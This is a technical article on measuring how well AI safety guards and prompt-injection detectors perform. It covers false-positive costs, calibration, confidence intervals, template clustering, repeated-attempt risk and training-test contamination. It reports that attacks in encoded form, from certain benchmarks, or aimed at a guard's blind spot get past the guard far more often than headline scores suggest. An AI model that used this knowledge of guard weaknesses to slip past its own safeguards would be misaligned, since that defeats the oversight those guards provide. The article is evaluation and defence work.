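Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its guard has a rejection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2%. The guard catches 990 attacks and wrongly flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 990 of its 20,970 flags, about 4.7%, are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, then

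share of flags that are correct = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Statisticians call this share precision. With 1,000 attacks in a million requests, it depends far more on the false positive rate than on the rejection rate:

| Rejection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
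| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

The guard in the last row misses 100 attacks, compared with 10 for the guard in the first row, but it raises one-twentieth as many false alarms. Many operators would prefer it, even though its advertised rejection rate would be nine percentage points lower.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks, where often about half the prompts are harmful. In Geada's test for Red Hat, 97.9% of the prompts that the small classifier blocked were harmful. If one request in a thousand were an attack and both error rates stayed the same, only about 3.5% of blocked prompts would be harmful. One in a thousand is an assumption, and the real proportion of attacks varies between services. If it were one in a hundred, about a third of the requests flagged by a guard with a 99% rejection rate and a 2% false positive rate would be attacks.

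False alarms also become more likely when a guard checks the same material in pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into overlapping windows and flags the document if any window looks like an injection. If each of *N* windows has a false positive rate *f* and errors are independent, the document's false positive rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 40,000 per window.

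Guards that check an answer while the main model is writing it also have many chances to make a mistake. Na's guard rechecks the answer after every sentence. At its default threshold, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

### When false alarms are worth the cost

In the million-request example, the guard blocks about 20 harmless requests for every attack it catches. Blocking is worthwhile if letting one attack through would do more harm than 20 wrongful refusals. An operator might accept that ratio for attacks seeking help with biological weapons, but not for attempts to make a chatbot swear. If the main model would have refused nine out of ten of the caught attacks anyway, the guard prevents only 99 successful attacks and blocks about 200 harmless requests for each one.

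As the threshold falls, each additional attack caught also comes with more false alarms. If the reasoning guard that Chegini and colleagues tested kept its measured rates on the same million requests, raising its false positive rate from 1% to 3% would catch 184 more attacks, with 109 additional false alarms for each. Raising it from 5% to the default 15.3% would catch another 309, with 333 additional false alarms for each.

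How much a false positive matters depends heavily on what happens after the flag. A user who gets a refusal from the main model can sometimes rephrase the request or explain its purpose, but Shire and Kim note that a prompt blocked by an input guard never reaches the model. A higher false positive rate is easier to accept if a flag only sends the request to a second check. *PGuard* tested this arrangement on responses to Alpaca's harmless instructions. The first guard flagged 0.215% of them, and a slower guard that reviewed those flags reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. The second guard read only about one response in 465. It could not catch harmful responses that the first guard had missed, so the combined rejection rate could not exceed the first guard's.

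People can also do the second check, but at one minute per flag they would need about 350 hours to review the 20,970 flags in the example.

### Reading scores as probabilities

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the prompt is harmful only if the guard is calibrated, so that 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts. A perfectly calibrated guard has an ECE of zero.

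Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and they describe anything above 10% as poor. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration was worse on jailbreaks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%, so even a guard that classifies attacks well can give misleading confidence scores.

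Newer guards still have this weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of the paper's own guard, which had an average ECE of 8.75%. Qwen3Guard also gave substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a reviewer would miss these errors.

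A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It reduced the ECE of Na's guard from 4.3% to 1.5%. When Liu and colleagues chose the constant on one dataset and applied it to others, Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Temperature scaling can make the scores easier to interpret. For a guard with two labels, though, it doesn't change the order of the scores or the ROC curve, so the guard catches no more attacks at a given false positive rate.

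Better calibration can still help an operator decide which cases to review. *UniGuard* let a guard decide a case only when its confidence passed a threshold tuned on development data, and sent all other cases to a person or a stronger model. A version trained without the paper's calibration method did well on the cases it decided, but it decided so few that most would have gone to review.

A guard that is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark will overestimate how likely real prompts are to be harmful if harmful prompts are rarer in real traffic. Suppose half the benchmark's prompts are harmful and the guard gives a prompt a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 that it is harmful. If only one real prompt in a thousand is harmful, and harmful and harmless prompts otherwise look the same as in the benchmark, those odds must be divided by 999. They fall to about 1 to 10, which is a 9% chance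 that the prompt is harmful.

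## What sample size and repeated attempts do to a 99% figure

A test contains only a sample of the attacks it could have included. Another sample would give a slightly different rejection rate, even for the same guard at the same threshold. A confidence interval describes this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the guard's true rate over all the attacks the sample was drawn from. The usual choice is a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

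| Prompts rejected | 95% interval for the rejection rate | Same interval as a miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 990 of 1,000 | 98.2% to 99.5% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 98.8% to 99.2% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The observed rate is 99% in every row. With only 100 prompts, though, the highest plausible miss rate is about 30 times the lowest.

### Calculating the interval

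These figures are Wilson intervals. If a guard rejects a share *r* of *n* prompts, the limits are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 990 of 1,000, this gives 98.8% plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. The interval extends further below 99% than above it, since no rate can exceed 100%.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), but it works badly near 100%. It gives an upper limit of 101% for a score of 99 out of 100, and an interval of zero width for a perfect score, as if the result were certain. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text from language models, avoids the simpler formula for this reason. For 180 successes in 180 trials, the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%.

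*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests. With 100 items, 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over true rates from 0 to 100%, and the formula does much worse for a guard with a true rate near 100%. A guard with a true rejection rate of 99% has a 37% chance of rejecting all 100 prompts. When it does, the normal formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. For this guard and test size, the Wilson interval contains the true rate about 92% of the time.

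*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for tests with thousands of items. But for guards, the number of misses matters more than the number of prompts, and 1,000 prompts may produce only ten misses. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so evaluators have little reason to use the normal formula.

Results for single categories need intervals even more. Young's test includes several categories of ten prompts, and a guard that rejects all ten in one category could have a true rejection rate there as low as 72%. The same formula applies to false positives. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 26 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered, which is compatible with a true rate from 18% to 35%.

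### When a guard misses nothing

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A guard that misses none of 300 prompts could still have a miss rate of up to about 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a miss. If the guard misses one prompt, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 470 prompts instead of 300.

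(The rule gives a limit on one side only, at 95% confidence. The Wilson interval allows for error on both sides, so its limit is slightly higher, at about 1.3% for no misses in 300.)

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, along with asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. For a guard, the equivalent question is how hard the attacks were. The limit is an upper bound on the miss rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. A guard with no misses in 50 prompts has a limit of 6% because the test is small, and that limit isn't evidence of a weak guard.

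### How 1,000 prompts can carry the information of 64

All these calculations assume that each prompt is an independent random draw from the attacks the figure is supposed to describe. Adversarial test sets rarely meet this assumption, because people choose the prompts deliberately. A larger sample narrows the interval without making the prompts more representative. For attack success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues likewise worry more about whether the test measures the right thing than about sampling error.

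Prompts also often share a template, a disguise that the compiler wraps around many different requests. If the guard detects the disguise, it may catch every prompt that uses it, and if not, it may miss most of them. The fiftieth prompt from a template therefore adds much less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For templates with *m* prompts each, it is

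design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the guard's verdicts on two prompts from the same template. A correlation of zero means that sharing a template makes no difference, and a correlation of one means that the guard always treats the whole template alike. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

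Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates of 50 prompts each, with a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64. Using 64 instead of 1,000 widens the Wilson interval for an observed rate of 99% from 98.2–99.5% to about 92.6–99.9%.

Adding prompts to the same templates hardly helps, but adding templates does:

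| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, but large effects do occur in tests of language models. Miller compared standard errors (a measure of sampling uncertainty) calculated with and without allowing for related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for them made the standard error 3.05 times larger, so the test's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, the standard error was 1.88 times larger. A guard test that translates each attack into several languages has the same structure.

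*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, found an even larger effect. Accounting for shared prompts and games made its intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small.

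Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Prompt Guard 2 caught all 10,000 of Fomin's extraction attempts, which by that rule would put its miss rate below 0.03%. But the attempts were so alike that we can infer little from this limit about its miss rate on attempts to extract other secrets in other settings.

### Resampling by template

Evaluators don't need to know the correlation to allow for it. They can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test's own results. To allow for templates, the evaluator draws whole templates instead of single prompts:

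1. Group the prompts by template, keeping the guard's verdict on each.
2. Draw as many templates as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the rejection rate over all the prompts in the drawn templates.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval depends on how the misses are spread across templates and on whether prompts or templates are resampled, as well as on the count of 990 rejections. If the guard misses ten of the 1,000 prompts and all ten come from one of the 20 templates, resampling single prompts gives an interval of 98.3% to 99.6%, while resampling templates gives 97% to 100%. If the ten misses came from ten different templates, resampling templates would give 98.6% to 99.4%.

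*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes this kind of resampling and also groups repeated answers to the same question. Young resampled individual prompts, so the published intervals are too narrow if many of the jailbreaks in that test share templates.

Resampling by template is still unreliable when there are few templates. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with related questions, both the bootstrap and the normal formula with Miller's correction gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own difficulty achieved the stated coverage. If the guard misses nothing, every resample gives exactly 100%, but an evaluator can count templates instead. When a guard misses nothing on 20 templates, up to about 14% of similar templates could still get past it.

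### Comparing two guards on the same prompts

Suppose guard A rejects 990 of 1,000 prompts and guard B rejects 980 of the same 1,000. Their Wilson intervals, 98.2% to 99.5% and 96.9% to 98.7%, overlap. The test may still be able to distinguish the guards, because separate intervals don't account for both guards facing the same prompts.

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the guards disagree. Let *b* be the number that only guard A rejects and *c* the number that only guard B rejects. If the guards were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

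χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The result depends on how much the misses overlap:

| Misses | Only A rejects (*b*) | Only B rejects (*c*) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| B misses all ten prompts that A misses, and ten more | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| The guards have no misses in common | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The rejection rates are the same in both rows, but only the top row shows a significant difference. Others can't run this test from the two rates alone, but they can if developers publish each guard's verdict on every prompt. When the guards disagree on only a few prompts, an exact calculation is safer than χ². For example, ten disagreements that all favour A are like ten coin tosses that all land the same way, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

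Comparing many guards raises the chance of a false finding. Young compared ten guards, which makes 45 pairs, and therefore lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 0.11%. The result in the top row would not have met the lower threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison to several models at once and accounts for related questions.

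Allowing for shared templates also matters when comparing two guards. If all ten disagreements came from one template, they would count as little more than one. With 20 templates of 50 prompts each, the difference between the guards would be one percentage point, with a standard error of about one point under Miller's formula for paired and clustered data, so it would not be significant. Evaluators can also resample templates and recalculate the difference each time.

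### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker can send more than one prompt. If a guard misses each try with probability *p*, it catches one try with probability 1 − *p* and catches *k* independent tries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With a miss rate of 1%, this passes one half at 69 tries, reaches 63% at 100 and passes 95% at 300.

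When an evaluator puts an estimated miss rate into this formula, the result is more uncertain than the estimate itself. For a guard that rejected 990 of 1,000 independent prompts, the chance of at least one miss in 100 tries could be from 42% to 84%. For a guard that rejected 99 of 100, it could be from 16% to more than 99%.

If a guard misses 1% of harmful prompts and the main model complies with only one in ten of those, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is 9.5%.

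Repeated attempts also produce flags that the operator can act on. At a miss rate of 1%, an attacker makes 99 flagged attempts on average before one gets through. If the operator suspends an account after five flags, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of getting an attempt through before losing the account. That figure covers a single account, and the attacker may open another.

### Two guards that both score 99%

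The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of getting through, independent of the others. Whether that is realistic depends on why the guard misses prompts.

Imagine one guard that misses any attack 1% of the time, at random. Another guard always misses one narrow kind of attack, which makes up 1% of the test, and catches everything else. Call them the random guard and the blind-spot guard. Both have an expected score of 99%, but they offer very different protection:

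| Attacker | Random guard | Blind-spot guard |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Picks a new attack at random for each of 100 tries | 63% | 63% |
| Knows the blind spot and tries once | 1% | 100% |

The percentages are the chances of at least one miss. Against the blind-spot guard, resending a blocked attack is useless, so the formula greatly overstates the risk from an attacker who does only that. The formula is right for someone who samples new attacks from the same population as the test. It greatly understates the risk from someone who has found the blind spot or heard about it from others. That attacker also triggers no flags, so limits on repeated attempts offer no protection. (An attacker who learns from each response can search for the blind spot, which makes this a question for adaptive testing.)

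If a guard consistently misses one kind of attack, the developer can train it on that kind once someone reports it, but if a guard misses attacks at random, there is no particular kind to train on.

Real guards can fall between these extremes. A guard that computes a fixed score gives an identical prompt the same verdict every time, so an attacker must at least change the wording. Some evaluations add a little randomness to the verdict. Young, for example, ran each guard with random sampling at a low setting, but tried each prompt only once. One run over 1,000 prompts can't show whether a guard's misses are random or systematic. To find out, an evaluator has to test each attack many times, in different wordings, and record each attack's miss rate separately.

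### Estimating risk over many tries

Recent studies have done this for language models, though not for guards on their own. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models. They compared the model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
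|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If every request had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer from Phi-4 on each try, practically all of them would have produced one within 10,000 tries. Almost three-quarters never did, so the risk must be concentrated in certain requests. Llama and Qwen also had the same rate on one try but ended up ten percentage points apart. The two columns use different methods of choosing an answer, which may explain some of the increase.

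The chance of a harmful answer could also change by several orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to disguise them. A model's measured risk on one wording is therefore a poor guide to its risk on another.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate on one try can also hide a change in risk. They sampled 49 answers from Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests, at different levels of randomness. The average success rate stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. But as randomness increased, more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose.

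Brute-force testing takes many samples when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by sampling from a version of the model that they had altered to give harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results to match the original. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries from results on 100, using 159 harmful requests, three attack methods and two models. The obvious method, which puts each request's success rate over 100 tries into the repeated-attempts formula, gave predictions that were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, mostly too low. This method assumes that a request with no successes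 in 100 tries will never succeed. By the rule of three, such a request could still have a success rate of up to 3%. Even at 0.5%, it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues assumed that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, and estimated its shape from the data. This reduced the average error to 1.66 points. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was behind another after one try but ahead by the fifteenth.

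Suppose a guard falls between the two extremes, with a miss rate that averages 1% but varies between attacks according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. It would almost never miss most attacks but would often miss a few. An attacker who keeps trying one randomly chosen attack would have a 22% chance of getting through within 100 tries and a 37% chance within 1,000. Against the random guard, the chances would be 63% and more than 99.9%.

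Operators also need to estimate the combined risk from all their users. If *n* users send one attack each and attack *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). A few attacks with a high chance of success can account for most of this risk, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore extrapolated from the ten most successful queries in a test to the most successful ones likely to appear in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later queries come from the same population as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt.

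## When the guard has trained on attacks like those in the test

A confidence interval describes how a guard would do on more attacks from the same population as the test prompts. If the guard's training data also came from that population, a high rejection rate may mostly reflect familiarity with such attacks. Researchers call this overlap contamination or leakage. It ranges from exact copies of test prompts in the training data to similarities that no text search would find.

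### Identical prompts and paraphrases

*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers searched its training data for the benchmarks they planned to use. They found 899 of the 900 items in one benchmark's test set, which had been included by mistake, and dropped that benchmark. They also found 149 of another benchmark's 1,000 items, so they tested only on the other 851.

A partial overlap may do little harm. If a share *o* of the harmful test prompts also appears in the training data, and the guard catches all of those, then

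miss rate on new prompts = reported miss rate / (1 − *o*).

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a 21.3% overlap between a guard's training data and the test prompts of Aegis-2.0, even though the developers had filtered the data against several held-out sets. If the overlap among harmful prompts were the same and the guard caught every overlapping prompt, a reported miss rate of 1% would mean about 1.3% on new prompts. With a 90% overlap, it would mean 10%.

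*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies of test prompts from the training data leaves behind paraphrases and synthetic data based on those prompts. A guard trained on one version of a request may recognise another. Shire and Kim therefore kept every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data.

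### Shared templates

Templates shared between the training and test sets can raise a guard's score even when no prompt appears twice. For *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts, most by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents, and trained a classifier on them in two ways.

In one version, Akhi set aside a random tenth of the training prompts for testing, and the classifier labelled all of them correctly. But 70.1% of those test prompts started with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. In the other version, Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of the training data entirely. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% that a guard would get by flagging everything. The rejection rate was 65.7%. The classifier still caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on, but it caught only 18.2% of attacks hidden in an encoding,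 which was one of the three kinds left out.

Giving the classifier more examples of the kinds already in its training data did not help, but adding 24 examples of two missing kinds raised its accuracy on a test of those kinds from 66.7% to 96.5%. On a separate set of prompts in new encodings, its rejection rate rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts it let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had learned to treat encoded text as an attack because its training data contained no harmless examples of it. Training on a few attacks similar to those in the test can therefore produce a high rejection rate without teaching the guard to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones.

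### Shared datasets and input formats

Many developers follow the standard practice of training on one part of a dataset and testing on another, but both parts have the same authors, format and habits of wording. Akhi ran Deepset's injection detector on the test part of Deepset's own dataset. It caught 59 of the 60 injections and passed all 56 legitimate prompts. On Akhi's prompts, it caught every attack but also flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts. Someone who saw only the first test would think the detector had almost no false positives.

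*Passing the Test You Trained On* describes a similar problem with PIGuard, another injection detector. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections placed in emails, tables and code. BIPIA's attacks are split into a training half and a test half, and a search of PIGuard's data found none of the test half. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections from BIPIA's test half. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an AI agent using software tools, it caught 2.1%.

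Including the attacks from BIPIA's training half would have raised PIGuard's score only from 95.1% to 97.9%. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain-tumour scans, warns against concluding from such a small difference that contamination was not a problem. A score can stay about the same after the copies are removed because the remaining items still resemble the training data.

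PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. The evaluation placed all 62 inside the outputs of an agent's tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine instructions are too few to measure a small difference, but there is no sign that training on the instructions helped, and the format of the input seems to have mattered more.

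The Horizon-Labs detector, which did best on both agent benchmarks in that evaluation, supports this explanation. A search of five of its training datasets found no attacks from the benchmarks, but the detector had trained on inputs in a similar format. Operators should want a guard that has trained on the kind of input it will screen, but the rejection rate is misleading when the test resembles the training data and the operator's traffic does not.

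### Shared generators and labelling models

If the same language model writes the training attacks and the test attacks, the guard can learn that model's style. A separate test set can also contain reworded versions of old attacks. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a 50-item test for the small guard of the same name. The paper acknowledges that this caused some leakage, since the model could reproduce attacks that were already public.

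When the same language model labels the training data and the test, the test doesn't count mistakes that the guard learned from that model's labels. Suppose the test contains 1,000 harmful prompts and the model wrongly labels 50 of them harmless. A guard that has learned to copy the model's labels perfectly rejects the other 950, so its measured rejection rate is 100%. Its true rate is 95%, because it accepts the 50 mislabelled prompts.

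Many guards are also built on a language model already trained on large amounts of public text. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) say this text almost certainly includes well-known injection datasets. Comparing dates can sometimes rule that out. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested Llama-3.1-8B as a detector because its training data ended six months before AgentDojo was released, which means it can't have memorized the benchmark. The model caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections at a false positive rate of 1%.

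### Choosing a threshold or version on the test set

Developers can inflate a score without training on any test prompts, by choosing the threshold that scores best on them. GuardNet had an F1 of 0.77 on its 50-item test at the usual threshold of 0.5. Neves and colleagues tried other thresholds on the same items and reached an F1 of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.65. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which they describe as a blind test, the best F1 was 0.714. That figure is also inflated, because they tried thresholds on those 200 prompts and chose 0.80 instead of keeping 0.65.

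Tuning the threshold separately for each dataset has a similar effect. Goehausen and Sousa used one threshold for all 16 of their datasets, which gave their detector an F1 of 80.2% on 125 BIPIA prompts. When they used those same prompts to choose a threshold that matched a competitor's false positive rate, F1 rose to 91.9%. They call this "double-dipping" and warn that it slightly overstates performance.

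When a developer uses a test to pick the best of several versions of a guard, the winning score tends to overstate that version's true rejection rate. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true rejection rate of 97%, and tests them all on the same 100 attacks. If their misses are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one version catches all 100 and a 99% chance that at least one catches 99 or more. Versions of one guard tend to miss the same prompts, so the real effect is usually smaller. To avoid this problem, a developer can choose the version and threshold on a separate validation set and use the test set only once.

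Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that the company tried more than 20 configurations of this injection detector. Accuracy was 99.93% on its evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. The rejection rate fell only from 99.94% to 99.74%, but the published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.1% to about 9%. A reader who looked only at the rejection rate would therefore miss almost all of the decline in accuracy.

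### What contamination checks can find

The simplest check is to search for sequences of words that appear in both the training data and the test. Short sequences match by chance because they contain common phrases. Long ones rarely do, but changing a word or two can prevent a match, and a nine-word prompt can't match if the check requires ten words in a row.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, used this check on Tri-Guard, a guard that reviews the actions an AI agent plans to take. They compared its training data with six groups of texts from their two test benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm, and found no shared sequences of ten words or more. They took this as a sign that Tri-Guard had generalised rather than memorised.

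The audit makes it unlikely that those texts were copied, but it cannot rule out shared sources. Sun and colleagues took training tasks from four other benchmarks and had the language model GPT-5.4 rewrite them for agents. Rewriting breaks up long word sequences but can keep the underlying request, so the audit could easily miss a test task and a training task that came from the same original request. The audit also did not check for shared attack templates, because the six groups contained tasks and tool descriptions but not the templates.

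Related requests are common in these benchmarks. Two of the four training sources were HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and Chao and colleagues took part of JailbreakBench from HarmBench. Rewritten HarmBench tasks in a guard's training data could therefore match some JailbreakBench requests in meaning and still pass a ten-word check. This doesn't show that Tri-Guard's results on ASB and AgentHarm are inflated.

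Embedding similarity can find many paraphrases that word matching misses. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each test item, the evaluator finds the most similar training item. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that at least 99.7% of test items on every benchmark had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest training item, where the maximum is 1. The cutoff is a judgement call, and two attacks on different subjects can share a template without being close in meaning. A strict cutoff can also remove useful data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that a stricter rule for near matches, based on shared words, deleted too many harmless examples on the same topics as attacks.

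High similarity doesn't show that the overlap raised the score, either. To test for this, the StepGuard developers removed training examples with tools very similar to those in the benchmarks and retrained the guard. Its performance did not fall consistently. This is stronger evidence about the effect of overlap than a similarity score, but it covers only the kind of overlap they removed.

A dataset-identity classifier tests for a broader problem by predicting which dataset a prompt came from. If it succeeds, a guard may be able to use the same clues. Fomin trained one on features from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It identified the correct dataset out of 18 for 96.6% of prompts, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Average text similarity was only modestly higher within datasets (0.635) than between them (0.545), so an embedding check might not have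 raised concern. The classifier's accuracy shows that the clues exist, but not that a particular guard relies on them.

| Kind of overlap | Word sequences | Embedding similarity | Dataset-identity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts | finds most | finds | misses |
| Paraphrases | misses most | finds many | misses |
| Shared templates | finds if the wording is long and unchanged | finds some | may reveal |
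| Shared dataset or generator | misses most | finds some | may reveal |
| Shared labelling model | misses | misses | misses |
| Threshold or version chosen on the test | misses | misses | misses |

Most of these checks also require the training data, which few developers publish. Of the 15 detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, only two came with enough information to audit.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

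A more direct way to measure the effect of a shared dataset is to train without it. Fomin did this with his 18 datasets, which contain roughly 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He trained his own probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and did not test commercial guards this way.

In ordinary cross-validation, an evaluator mixes all the datasets, divides the prompts into five random parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset is then in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing works differently:

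1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

As a formula, the result for dataset *i* is

LODO*ᵢ* = *M*(*f*₋*ᵢ*, *Dᵢ*),

where *Dᵢ* is the dataset, *f*₋*ᵢ* is a classifier trained on all the others, and *M* is a measure such as accuracy or AUC. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for a guard that scores at random and 1 for a guard that scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password task, which left 17 to test.

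| Language model the probe reads | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The reported gaps range from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For Llama, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11.

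Six of the datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy with and without training on the same source. These figures are percentages for the Llama probe, and the two columns use different samples from each dataset:

| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | password extraction attempts | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | mixed | 94.5 | 69.1 |
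| Qualifire | mixed | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | harmless emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | mixed | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | mixed | 97.9 | 96.7 |

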